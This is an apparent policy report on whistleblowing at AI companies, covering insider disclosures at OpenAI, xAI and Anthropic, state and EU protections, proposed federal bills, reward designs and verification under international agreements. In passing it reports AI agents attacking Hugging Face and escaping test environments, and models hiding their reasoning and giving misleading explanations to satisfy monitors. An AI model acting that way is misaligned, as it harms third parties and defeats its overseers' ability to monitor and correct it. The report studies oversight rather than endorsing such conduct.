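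AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reviewed more than 70 cases and chose 22 to publish. Six involve people who gave their names, and 16 involve anonymous sources who went to journalists. OpenAI accounts for six of the anonymous cases and xAI for five. These numbers don't show which companies behave worst, because AIWI selected the cases, relied on public sources and didn't ask the companies to confirm them. Some cases have little to do with training models, such as Frances Haugen's disclosure of documents about harm from Facebook's products.

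### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AI became more powerful. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose equity they already owned. Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that AIWI puts at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

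The hypothetical engineer in the earlier examples also stands to lose $2 million. Kokotajlo wasn't reporting a violation, but his decision suggests that at least some insiders would risk that much to be free to speak.

OpenAI's agreements banning criticism of the company bound more than 500 former employees for life, according to a post on the forum LessWrong that AIWI cites. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and would release most former staff from the ban. In July, insiders complained to the SEC that the company's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before approaching a regulator. OpenAI denied trying to prevent such reports and published its whistleblowing policy a few months later, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

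Of the disclosures described here, this is the clearest example of insiders telling a regulator that an AI company was breaking the law. Outsiders could also check it easily, because anyone with a copy of the agreements could read the disputed terms.

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems. When he resigned that May, he said the team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports. The promise was voluntary, so breaking it would not have been a training violation. But only OpenAI's own records could show how many chips the team received, and a dispute over a compute filing would have the same weakness.

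In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms and create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The letter did not accuse any company of a particular violation. AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing SB 53, but says the direct link is unknown.

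### Warnings about safety testing

In April 2025, anonymous insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. They also said the company had tested earlier versions of some models instead of the released ones. A developer that did this today after promising otherwise in its safety framework could be violating SB 53. Outsiders could not tell from testing the released model which version the company had tested.

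Two OpenAI employees gave a more serious warning in 2026, months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. They emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

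The reporters saw the messages, so the account doesn't depend only on the employees' memories. OpenAI told the reporters it took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them, but recognised "a need to move faster". The emails do not prove that better monitoring would have stopped the attack.

No insider seems to have alerted the authorities first. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened. The employees' warning became public only in late September, more than two months after the attack. If they had sent it to a regulator with the power to inspect OpenAI's tests, the regulator would have had time to act on it.

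### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the company's current safety framework, so few employees could have been better placed to notice a false statement in those documents.

Robinson's criticism was about culture. In passages that thezvi quotes, he wrote that AI companies needed the layers of protection found in nuclear power plants and busy airports. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Joshua Achiam, who still worked there, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct".

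The passages contain no allegation that OpenAI published a false report. That is some evidence in the company's favour, though the writer of a report may not know whether another team's figures are wrong.

### Staff warnings about unreleased models

In November, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about unreleased models. More than two dozen sources described the companies' internal discussions. Some said that models had hidden how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models.

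OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It had already delayed pre-training one recent model to improve security.

Outsiders can't check these warnings by testing the models. But officials would have reason to suspect a falsified filing if a developer's confidential summary to California described a model as well controlled while its testers told journalists the opposite. No published account of the Axios report mentions such a contradiction.

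### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI then began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with an outside safety researcher, according to the Hindustan Times. A week later, around the start of October, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

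The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and put nothing in writing. Korbak said it objected to how he had communicated with METR, although he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She admitted opening one sensitive message by mistake and said she reported it immediately.

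All three deny leaking confidential information. According to the Associated Press (2026), they had argued inside OpenAI against designs that would make models harder to monitor, and Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

OpenAI, however, says a thorough investigation found that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their open letter described. In a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), the company said that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns and that it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. A spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

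Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what the larger breach was. Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argues that the reasons look like a pretext because they are weak and differ from one another. But an investigation into three people could find three different breaches. The disappearing messages might have supported either side, though Korbak says using them is a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. The researchers may also have drawn the investigators' attention by being outspoken, and the investigators may then have found a real breach.

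In their letter of 8 October, the three worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with outside assessors. OpenAI instead signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November.

The effect on remaining staff could last longer. Even without knowing why OpenAI fired the three, an engineer deciding whether to report a violation could worry that talking to outsiders might lead to a search of their phone. AIWI also lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to staff messages and email, to work out who could have seen leaked information. In 2024 the company reportedly dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks (Silicon, *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Companies have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets, but the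 tools they use to trace leaks could also identify someone who had contacted a regulator.

### How close the disclosures came to a training violation

The table classifies the main disclosures. "None reported" means the available accounts include no claim by the insiders that a law had been broken.

| What insiders alleged | Whom they told | Law they said was broken | Could outsiders check it? | What followed |
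|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreements restricted criticism and reports to regulators (2024) | The public and the SEC | Securities rules protecting whistleblowers | Yes, by reading the agreements | OpenAI changed its terms and published a policy |
| A safety team lacked promised compute (2024) | The public | None reported | No | OpenAI closed the team |
| OpenAI cut its safety testing (2025) | Journalists | None reported | Only partly | AIWI's summary gives no outcome |
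| OpenAI monitored its tests poorly (2026) | Executives, then journalists | None reported | Only after the attack | Executives made no changes before the attack |
| AI companies lack a safety culture (2026) | The public | None reported | Partly, from staff's professional backgrounds | A colleague publicly agreed |
| New designs could make models harder to monitor (2026) | Colleagues, executives and a board member | None reported | Not before release | OpenAI fired the researchers but denies a connection |
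| Unreleased models are hard to control (2026) | Journalists | None reported | No | Lawmakers called for more oversight |

Two other cases on AIWI's list more closely resemble violations of reporting requirements. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers said that its Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material. American law requires online services to report such material to a national clearing house when they become aware of it, and xAI had filed no reports in 2024. The workers' account doesn't prove that xAI broke this law, because they may have been describing a later period. But an insider's account can suggest that a company that filed no reports had something to report, and it could do the same for an undeclared training run.

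The other case involved Meta, which allegedly submitted a specially optimised version of a model to public benchmark tests instead of the version it released. This resembles a falsified filing, except that Meta was not reporting to a regulator. Outsiders could test the public version and see whether it performed as well.

Several things could explain why nobody has publicly alleged an undeclared run. Developers may be declaring every run they must. The rules are also new. The European duties began to apply in August 2025 and SB 53 in January 2026, so most of AIWI's cases happened too early to involve a breach of either. And an engineer who knew about an undeclared run might tell only the European Commission, which would have reason to keep the tip confidential. Concerns about culture are more likely to reach journalists because there is no agency to report them to.

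### Violations that outsiders alleged first

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Nolan (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI had used the model's safety report to clarify what it considered ambiguous language in its framework. The allegation remains disputed, but it shows that outsiders can sometimes spot a safeguard that may have been skipped without help from an informant. In this case, they could compare the framework with the report on the model because OpenAI had published both. They would have had much less to compare if OpenAI had kept the model for internal use.

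Outsiders also started the court cases over the Hugging Face attack. On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Four days later, California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

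These cases began when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which found the traces they left on its computers. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies disclosed some other incidents only after independent researchers discovered them. An undeclared training run that stayed inside a developer's own data centre would leave no traces on other companies' computers.

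California says it has had trouble getting answers from OpenAI, even with a known incident and the power to demand documents. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the complaint describes OpenAI's other responses to subpoenas as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

The California Attorney General's office asked anyone with information to come forward when it served a subpoena in October, and again when it sued OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Such appeals are routine and don't show that any insider has responded. Still, an employee who knew which records existed could tell the state what to ask for. A coalition of state attorneys general has also asked OpenAI to protect its employees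 from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Company whistleblowing policies

An employee who doesn't want to contact a regulator or journalist can use the company's own reporting channel. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, published companies' answers to detailed questions about these channels in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer the whistleblowing questions.

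| Policy in November 2025 | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the public read it? | Yes | No | No | Code of conduct only, with other policies internal |
| Does it explicitly cover breaches of the company's safety framework? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it explicitly cover misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators or the public? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
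| Does it allow anonymous reports? | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, without specified technical protection | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, with technical protection |
| Does it protect reports to regulators? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic was about to publish its policy when Transformer wrote about the subject in late 2025.

A falsified filing would probably count as a violation of law, which all four policies cover. The same may be true of a skipped test at a company subject to SB 53. But an employee without legal training might not realize this, so a policy that explicitly mentions misleading a regulator is more useful. All four companies also said they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if the report turns out to be wrong.

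The policies differ on deadlines for responding to reports. Google DeepMind said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee may go to a regulator. OpenAI and xAI said they set no deadlines. Even under Google DeepMind's schedule, an employee who reported a violation at the start of a 90-day training run might not get an outcome until the run ended.

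A policy also matters little if the people receiving reports have a reason to ignore them. Transformer points out that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company against a complaint. OpenAI told the institute that its whistleblowing staff could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without asking permission. Outsiders can't judge how well these channels work without figures on how many reports the company receives and what it does about them. As of late 2025, OpenAI had not committed to publishing such figures.

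### Surveys of AI workers

A good survey could show how many AI workers know about these channels and trust them. AIWI and Coventry University have designed one for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers whether employees are aware of possible concerns, what makes it hard to speak up, how they evaluate concerns and where they would report them. AIWI plans to publish a report, but its survey page doesn't give a sample size or any results.

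It will be difficult to confirm that anonymous respondents work at these companies. AIWI recruits through selected contacts and includes questions that it expects only insiders to answer correctly. It says it also monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, but promises on the same page that it collects no metadata. An engineer worried about being identified might notice the contradiction and abandon the survey.

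Participants also choose whether to respond. People with a grievance may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on the questions, which would make distrust look more common than it is. Frightened employees may avoid the survey, which would make distrust look less common than it is.

So far, the only reports come from interviews in which current and former staff told AIWI that many employees don't know about, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask how the system worked. Another expected that using it would bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI campaigns for better whistleblower protection and doesn't say how many people it interviewed, so these comments can't show how common such fears are.

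## Legal protection and rewards open to AI insiders

Most of the AI insiders described so far took their concerns to executives or journalists. Legal protection for someone who does the same today, or who goes to a regulator, depends on what they report, whom they tell and where they work.

Four people connected with the hypothetical developer, which has offices in California and Paris, would have different rights. A cluster engineer sees the undeclared run. A safety tester has a manager who wants the results altered. A contractor helped set up the run, and an employee of a cloud provider knows which chips the developer rented for it.

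### California

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry. SB 53 added rules for frontier developers and extra rights for "covered employees". *Labor Code section 1107* (Public.Law) defines these as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths after a developer loses control of a model, or harm after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

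A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53 or, even if nobody has broken the law, a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. To qualify as catastrophic, a risk must be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, objects that employees can hardly calculate such figures for a new kind of risk. It adds that a cyberattack in which a person directs the model would not count, however large.

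Nobody yet knows how many employees qualify. The Institute thinks a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risk. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, expects the definitions to cause long and expensive lawsuits. The uncertainty matters less for someone reporting a breach of SB 53, because the general law already protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a state or federal statute has been violated. SB 53's whistleblower section, reproduced by FindLaw, expressly preserves that protection for employees outside the definition.

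The safety tester is in the strongest position. Assessing these risks is their job, and if the altered results went into a public safety report or the confidential summary for the state, the developer could be making a false statement about catastrophic risk. The tester could tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53's list of recipients leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries, but the general law protects reports to any government agency. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) shows that the general law also protects an employee who refuses to take part in breaking the law.

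The cluster engineer is harder to protect, because the undeclared run breaks no Californian rule by itself. It may break a European one, but California's general whistleblower law covers violations of local, state and federal law, not EU law. An engineer in California who emailed the European Commission about the run might have no protection at home. They would be safer telling the Attorney General that the developer had no safety framework or was withholding its internal-use summaries, if they had reason to believe it, but an engineer who sees only the chips may know nothing about either.

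SB 53's whistleblower protection binds only companies that have started a training run above the law's compute threshold. In January 2026, the Institute counted two publicly known examples, OpenAI and xAI. A company that concealed such a run could claim that the protection did not apply, and the employee might need the company's compute records to prove otherwise.

Independent contractors are probably outside both sets of rules. The Institute suggests that someone who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue that they are really an employee. Agency workers have another argument, because the general law's definition of an employer includes "client employers", businesses that obtain workers through a labour contractor. Outside evaluators have less to rely on. According to Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, legislators cut protection for evaluation organisations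 at the last minute, so a non-disclosure agreement could stop an evaluator from taking a concern to a regulator.

The cloud provider's employee could use the general law, which does not require the violator to be their employer. But they would need reasonable cause to believe that the customer had violated SB 53, and a record of rented chips is unlikely to show that.

Neither set of rules would protect any of these people if they went to the press, as insiders did in most of AIWI's published cases.

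### Remedies in California

An employee who suffers retaliation can receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000 from the employer. That is 0.5% of the engineer's $2 million in equity, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The employer is also liable for damages under the general law, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Those damages could be much larger than the penalty. Luskin criticises SB 53 for not specifying back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and for allowing companies to require private arbitration.

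SB 53's rules of evidence may help a dismissed employee more than its penalty does. The employee has to show only that their report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. That would be hard for a company that gave shifting explanations. But these rules apply only if the employee made a protected report, and the law does not list a conversation with an outside evaluator such as METR as one.

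A court can also order temporary relief, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. The order stays in force while the company appeals. A tester whose shares vest in three months could gain more from keeping the job until then than from winning damages years later.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and brief their directors and officers every quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses. The Institute points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation. Someone with a sincere but weak suspicion could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified them.

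Protection also does not guarantee that officials will act. The Institute notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. Ganz and Koch cite a survey from AIWI, which Koch founded, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They do not say how many people responded. They also report that the Attorney General's office had announced plans to hire an AI expert.

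### New York and Illinois

The original version of New York's RAISE Act protected contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers as well as ordinary employees. Legislators removed these protections from the version Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

Existing state law makes up for some of the loss. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already covers former employees and many independent contractors, according to JD Supra. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists remedies including compensation for future lost earnings, punitive damages and a $10,000 civil penalty. Employees have two years to sue and can ask for a jury.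 They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when they expect the employer to destroy evidence.

Section 740 concerns the practices of the person's own employer. The contractor would therefore be better protected in New York than in California, but the cloud provider's employee would probably be less protected.

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition of a covered employee and adds Illinois's emergency management agency to the list of recipients to whom employees can report. It omits California's rules on evidence and temporary relief, and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry a civil penalty.

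Employees in Illinois would instead rely mainly on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which already covers substantial and specific dangers as well as violations of law. The new legislation adds a clause protecting any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. Unlike the clauses that protect reports to public bodies and supervisors, it does not specify a recipient or expressly require that the violator be the person's employer. No court has yet considered the clause, but one could read it as protecting the cloud provider's employee, and perhaps someone who spoke to a journalist.

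A drafting error in the AI law may worry cautious informants. The law exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from freedom-of-information requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 does not concern reports. Officials may have other grounds for keeping a report confidential, but an engineer deciding whether to trust the state with one would want the error corrected.

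Both states will also give the cluster engineer a new violation to report. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement, and both states will publish lists of the companies that have filed. An engineer in Chicago could check the list for their employer. But the statement covers only the company, its owners and its contacts, so a company that had filed could still start a new training run without telling anyone. Illinois can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file, or $90,000 over the hypothetical 90-day run.

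### The European Union

All four people would have protection if they worked in the EU. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states implement through their own laws, covers employees, former employees, the self-employed, and people working for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A cloud provider is a supplier, so its employee qualifies. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of that Act and has applied since 2 August 2026.

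A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers. The Paris engineer therefore does not have to settle whether the AI Act applies to a model the developer uses only internally. They can report to a public authority without telling the company first. If the company later dismisses them, it has to prove that the dismissal had nothing to do with the report.

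The Directive also protects some people who go to the press. They are protected if they reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, usually three months, though the 90-day run would be over by then. They are also protected if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, if reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or if officials might be colluding with the company.

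The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with officials afterwards. Ganz and Koch thought that American insiders might take their concerns there if the United States offered no expert alternative. Americans could use the tool, but a Californian engineer would probably struggle to enforce a French whistleblower law against a Californian employer. Most of the people who could report the hypothetical run may work outside the countries with the strongest protection.

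The table assumes that each person works in the place shown and reports to a public authority there.

| Insider | California | New York | Illinois from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster engineer who sees an undeclared run | Only with reason to suspect a breach of American law | Only with reason to suspect such a breach or a specific danger | Only with a good-faith belief in such a breach or a specific danger | Yes |
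| Safety tester told to alter results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent contractor | Probably not | Usually | Unclear | Yes |
| Cloud provider's employee | Yes, with reason to suspect that the customer broke American law | Probably not | Possibly | Yes |

### Bills before Congress

No federal law specifically protects AI insiders. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect those who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger.

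The danger standard has a long history in the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say the courts have not required an imminent catastrophe before an employee may speak up. They use the Hugging Face attack as an example. If an employee had foreseen that OpenAI's agents might escape their test environment and had warned the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them. Under the bill, the employee would not have needed to identify a violation of law to be protected.

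The bill would help the safety tester more than the cluster engineer, because hiding a model's ability to help with biological weapons could create a specific danger. An undeclared training run breaks no federal law, and its size alone may not show that anyone is in danger. The bill would also help the contractor. Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added contractors, although Luskin describes the original as covering them too. The cloud provider's employee could use the bill only if the provider counted as an AI company.

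Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The original bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

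Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but argue that it doesn't address some of the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. They want Congress to add provisions from other federal whistleblower laws. Their opening example is Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. A ban on dismissing whistleblowers does little for someone who has already left and whose former employer still controls their shares.

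The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification. If it became law, an employee who saw a developer break those duties could report a violation of federal law. California's general whistleblower law covers federal violations, so it would remain useful even if Congress overrode the duties in SB 53.

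The whistleblower rules in the bill itself are harder to predict. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that included whistleblower protections, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the July bill would make frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois a federal matter. By 1 December, Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which may help her version.

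### Awards for AI tips

None of the AI laws discussed here pays an award. The $10,000 available in California compensates whistleblowers for retaliation, so those who don't face retaliation receive nothing. Illinois puts the penalties it collects under its AI law into a fund that the Attorney General controls. Grassley's bill offers no awards either, and the EU Directive does not require member states to pay them.

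An AI insider could sometimes use an award programme designed for another purpose. The Legal 500 mentions the False Claims Act, which might apply if a developer sold a model to the federal government and lied about having tested it. The SEC might pay for a tip that a developer had misled investors. The hypothetical developer has no customers, but it may have assured investors that it obeys the law. In both cases the award would depend on whether the company had deceived the government or investors, however serious the training violation was.

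The closest existing design for an AI whistleblower reward is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025 to reward people who report illegal exports of AI chips. Whistleblowers would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, the same range the SEC pays, and protection from retaliation. The Act is not among the four chip bills that Lau and colleagues name as possible sources of language for this year's defence bill.

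Smuggling penalties are large because they can rise with the value of the goods. American export law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. Someone who illegally exported $100 million of chips could owe $200 million, and an informant could receive $20 million to $60 million.

A similar rule could work for undeclared training runs, using the cost of the computing instead of a sale price. The hypothetical run needs about 64,000 chips for 90 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, that is

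64,000 × 90 × 24 × $2 ≈ $276 million

A fine of twice that amount would be about $553 million, and a 10% award would be $55 million, far more than the engineer's $2 million in equity. California currently caps the fine at $1 million, so a 10% award there would be at most $100,000.

The formula would set the fine and award too low for a skipped safeguard. If the skipped test would have cost $100,000, the fine would be $200,000 and the award between $20,000 and $60,000, even if the test was the most important one in the company's framework. Skipped tests would still need a fixed or turnover-based penalty.

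Any award paid from collected fines depends on how officials choose to handle the case. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case moved to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department said it followed proper procedure. In November 2026, it added Megaspeed to its list of companies facing export restrictions. That may stop further sales, but it brings in no money to pay an informant.

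### Trade secrets

Developers have a serious objection to all these channels. The size of a training run, the model's design and its training methods are valuable secrets, and a tip may contain all of them. A state agency with weak computer security could lose them to a rival company or a foreign government. An employee might also use a supposed violation as cover for taking documents to a competitor.

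Supporters of whistleblower protection can reply that reporting a secret confidentially to an official differs from publishing it. American law has recognised this difference since 2016, when the Defend Trade Secrets Act gave people immunity under trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees. The EU Directive similarly treats a disclosure as lawful if the whistleblower had reasonable grounds to think it was necessary to reveal the breach.

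The American immunity for disclosing trade secrets has three gaps. It protects an insider from being sued over the disclosure but not from being fired. It applies only to suspected violations of law, so it may not help someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. It also covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, which leaves out the European Commission.

California's general whistleblower law does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, so it matters whether the cluster engineer counts as a covered employee under it. If they do not, the company could argue that it dismissed them for revealing the run's compute total, which it regards as a trade secret, and not for reporting a violation.

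An insider can reduce the risk by disclosing less. The engineer could tell the Attorney General which cluster to ask about and the dates of the run, without sending the model's design or any code. The state could then demand the logs itself. But a tip without documents is harder to distinguish from a mistaken one, and an official may not act on it.

### Insiders under an international agreement

If states agreed to limit AI training, the government that should protect an informant might be the one hiding a prohibited training run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups whistleblowers with satellite images and financial intelligence as methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. This helps detection, but it also means the informant may be committing a crime at home.

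Insiders could matter more for enforcing bans on AI research than for enforcing limits on training runs. A 2025 proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking chips. It would also prohibit certain AI research. A few researchers with a small number of chips could do some of that research, so inspectors would have less physical evidence to find and would rely more on people who had witnessed the work.

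An agreement could set up a protected channel to an international inspectorate and require states to let their citizens use it. Inspectors with physical access to data centres could also interview the people who work there. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such access can often replace monitoring technology that is not ready.

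An advantage of interviews is that no one has to volunteer. If ten of a laboratory's 500 staff know about a hidden run and inspectors interview 50 staff at random, the chance of interviewing at least one of the ten is about 65%. But if each of the ten has only a 10% chance of telling the truth when interviewed, the chance that inspectors learn about the run falls to about 10%.

The weapons inspections in Iraq showed how difficult it can be to get people to speak. In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without government observers, and to take them and their families out of the country for the interviews. In January 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that his team had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad, and all of them had insisted on meeting at the government's monitoring office or with an Iraqi official present.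 They had reason to fear for their relatives, and inspectors could not move entire extended families abroad.

Asylum would help an informant who could leave with their immediate family, but it might also attract false reports like Curveball's. An inspectorate could protect informants while it checked their claims, and make permanent residence depend on honest cooperation. Making residence depend on whether the inspectorate found a violation would punish informants for honest mistakes.

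Governments object most strongly to payment, and would probably regard a foreign-funded award for secrets as espionage. They can treat even unpaid disclosures as espionage. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper details of the country's weapons programme in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for treason and espionage.

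A treaty could answer part of the objection by having each state consent to the payments in advance. The inspectorate, not a rival government, would pay the informant, and only for information about breaches of the agreement. States could also limit payments to the cost of resettlement and lost earnings, which would look less like buying secrets. But an AI engineer may know about military systems as well as training runs, and a government could still prosecute the engineer by claiming that they had revealed information about both.
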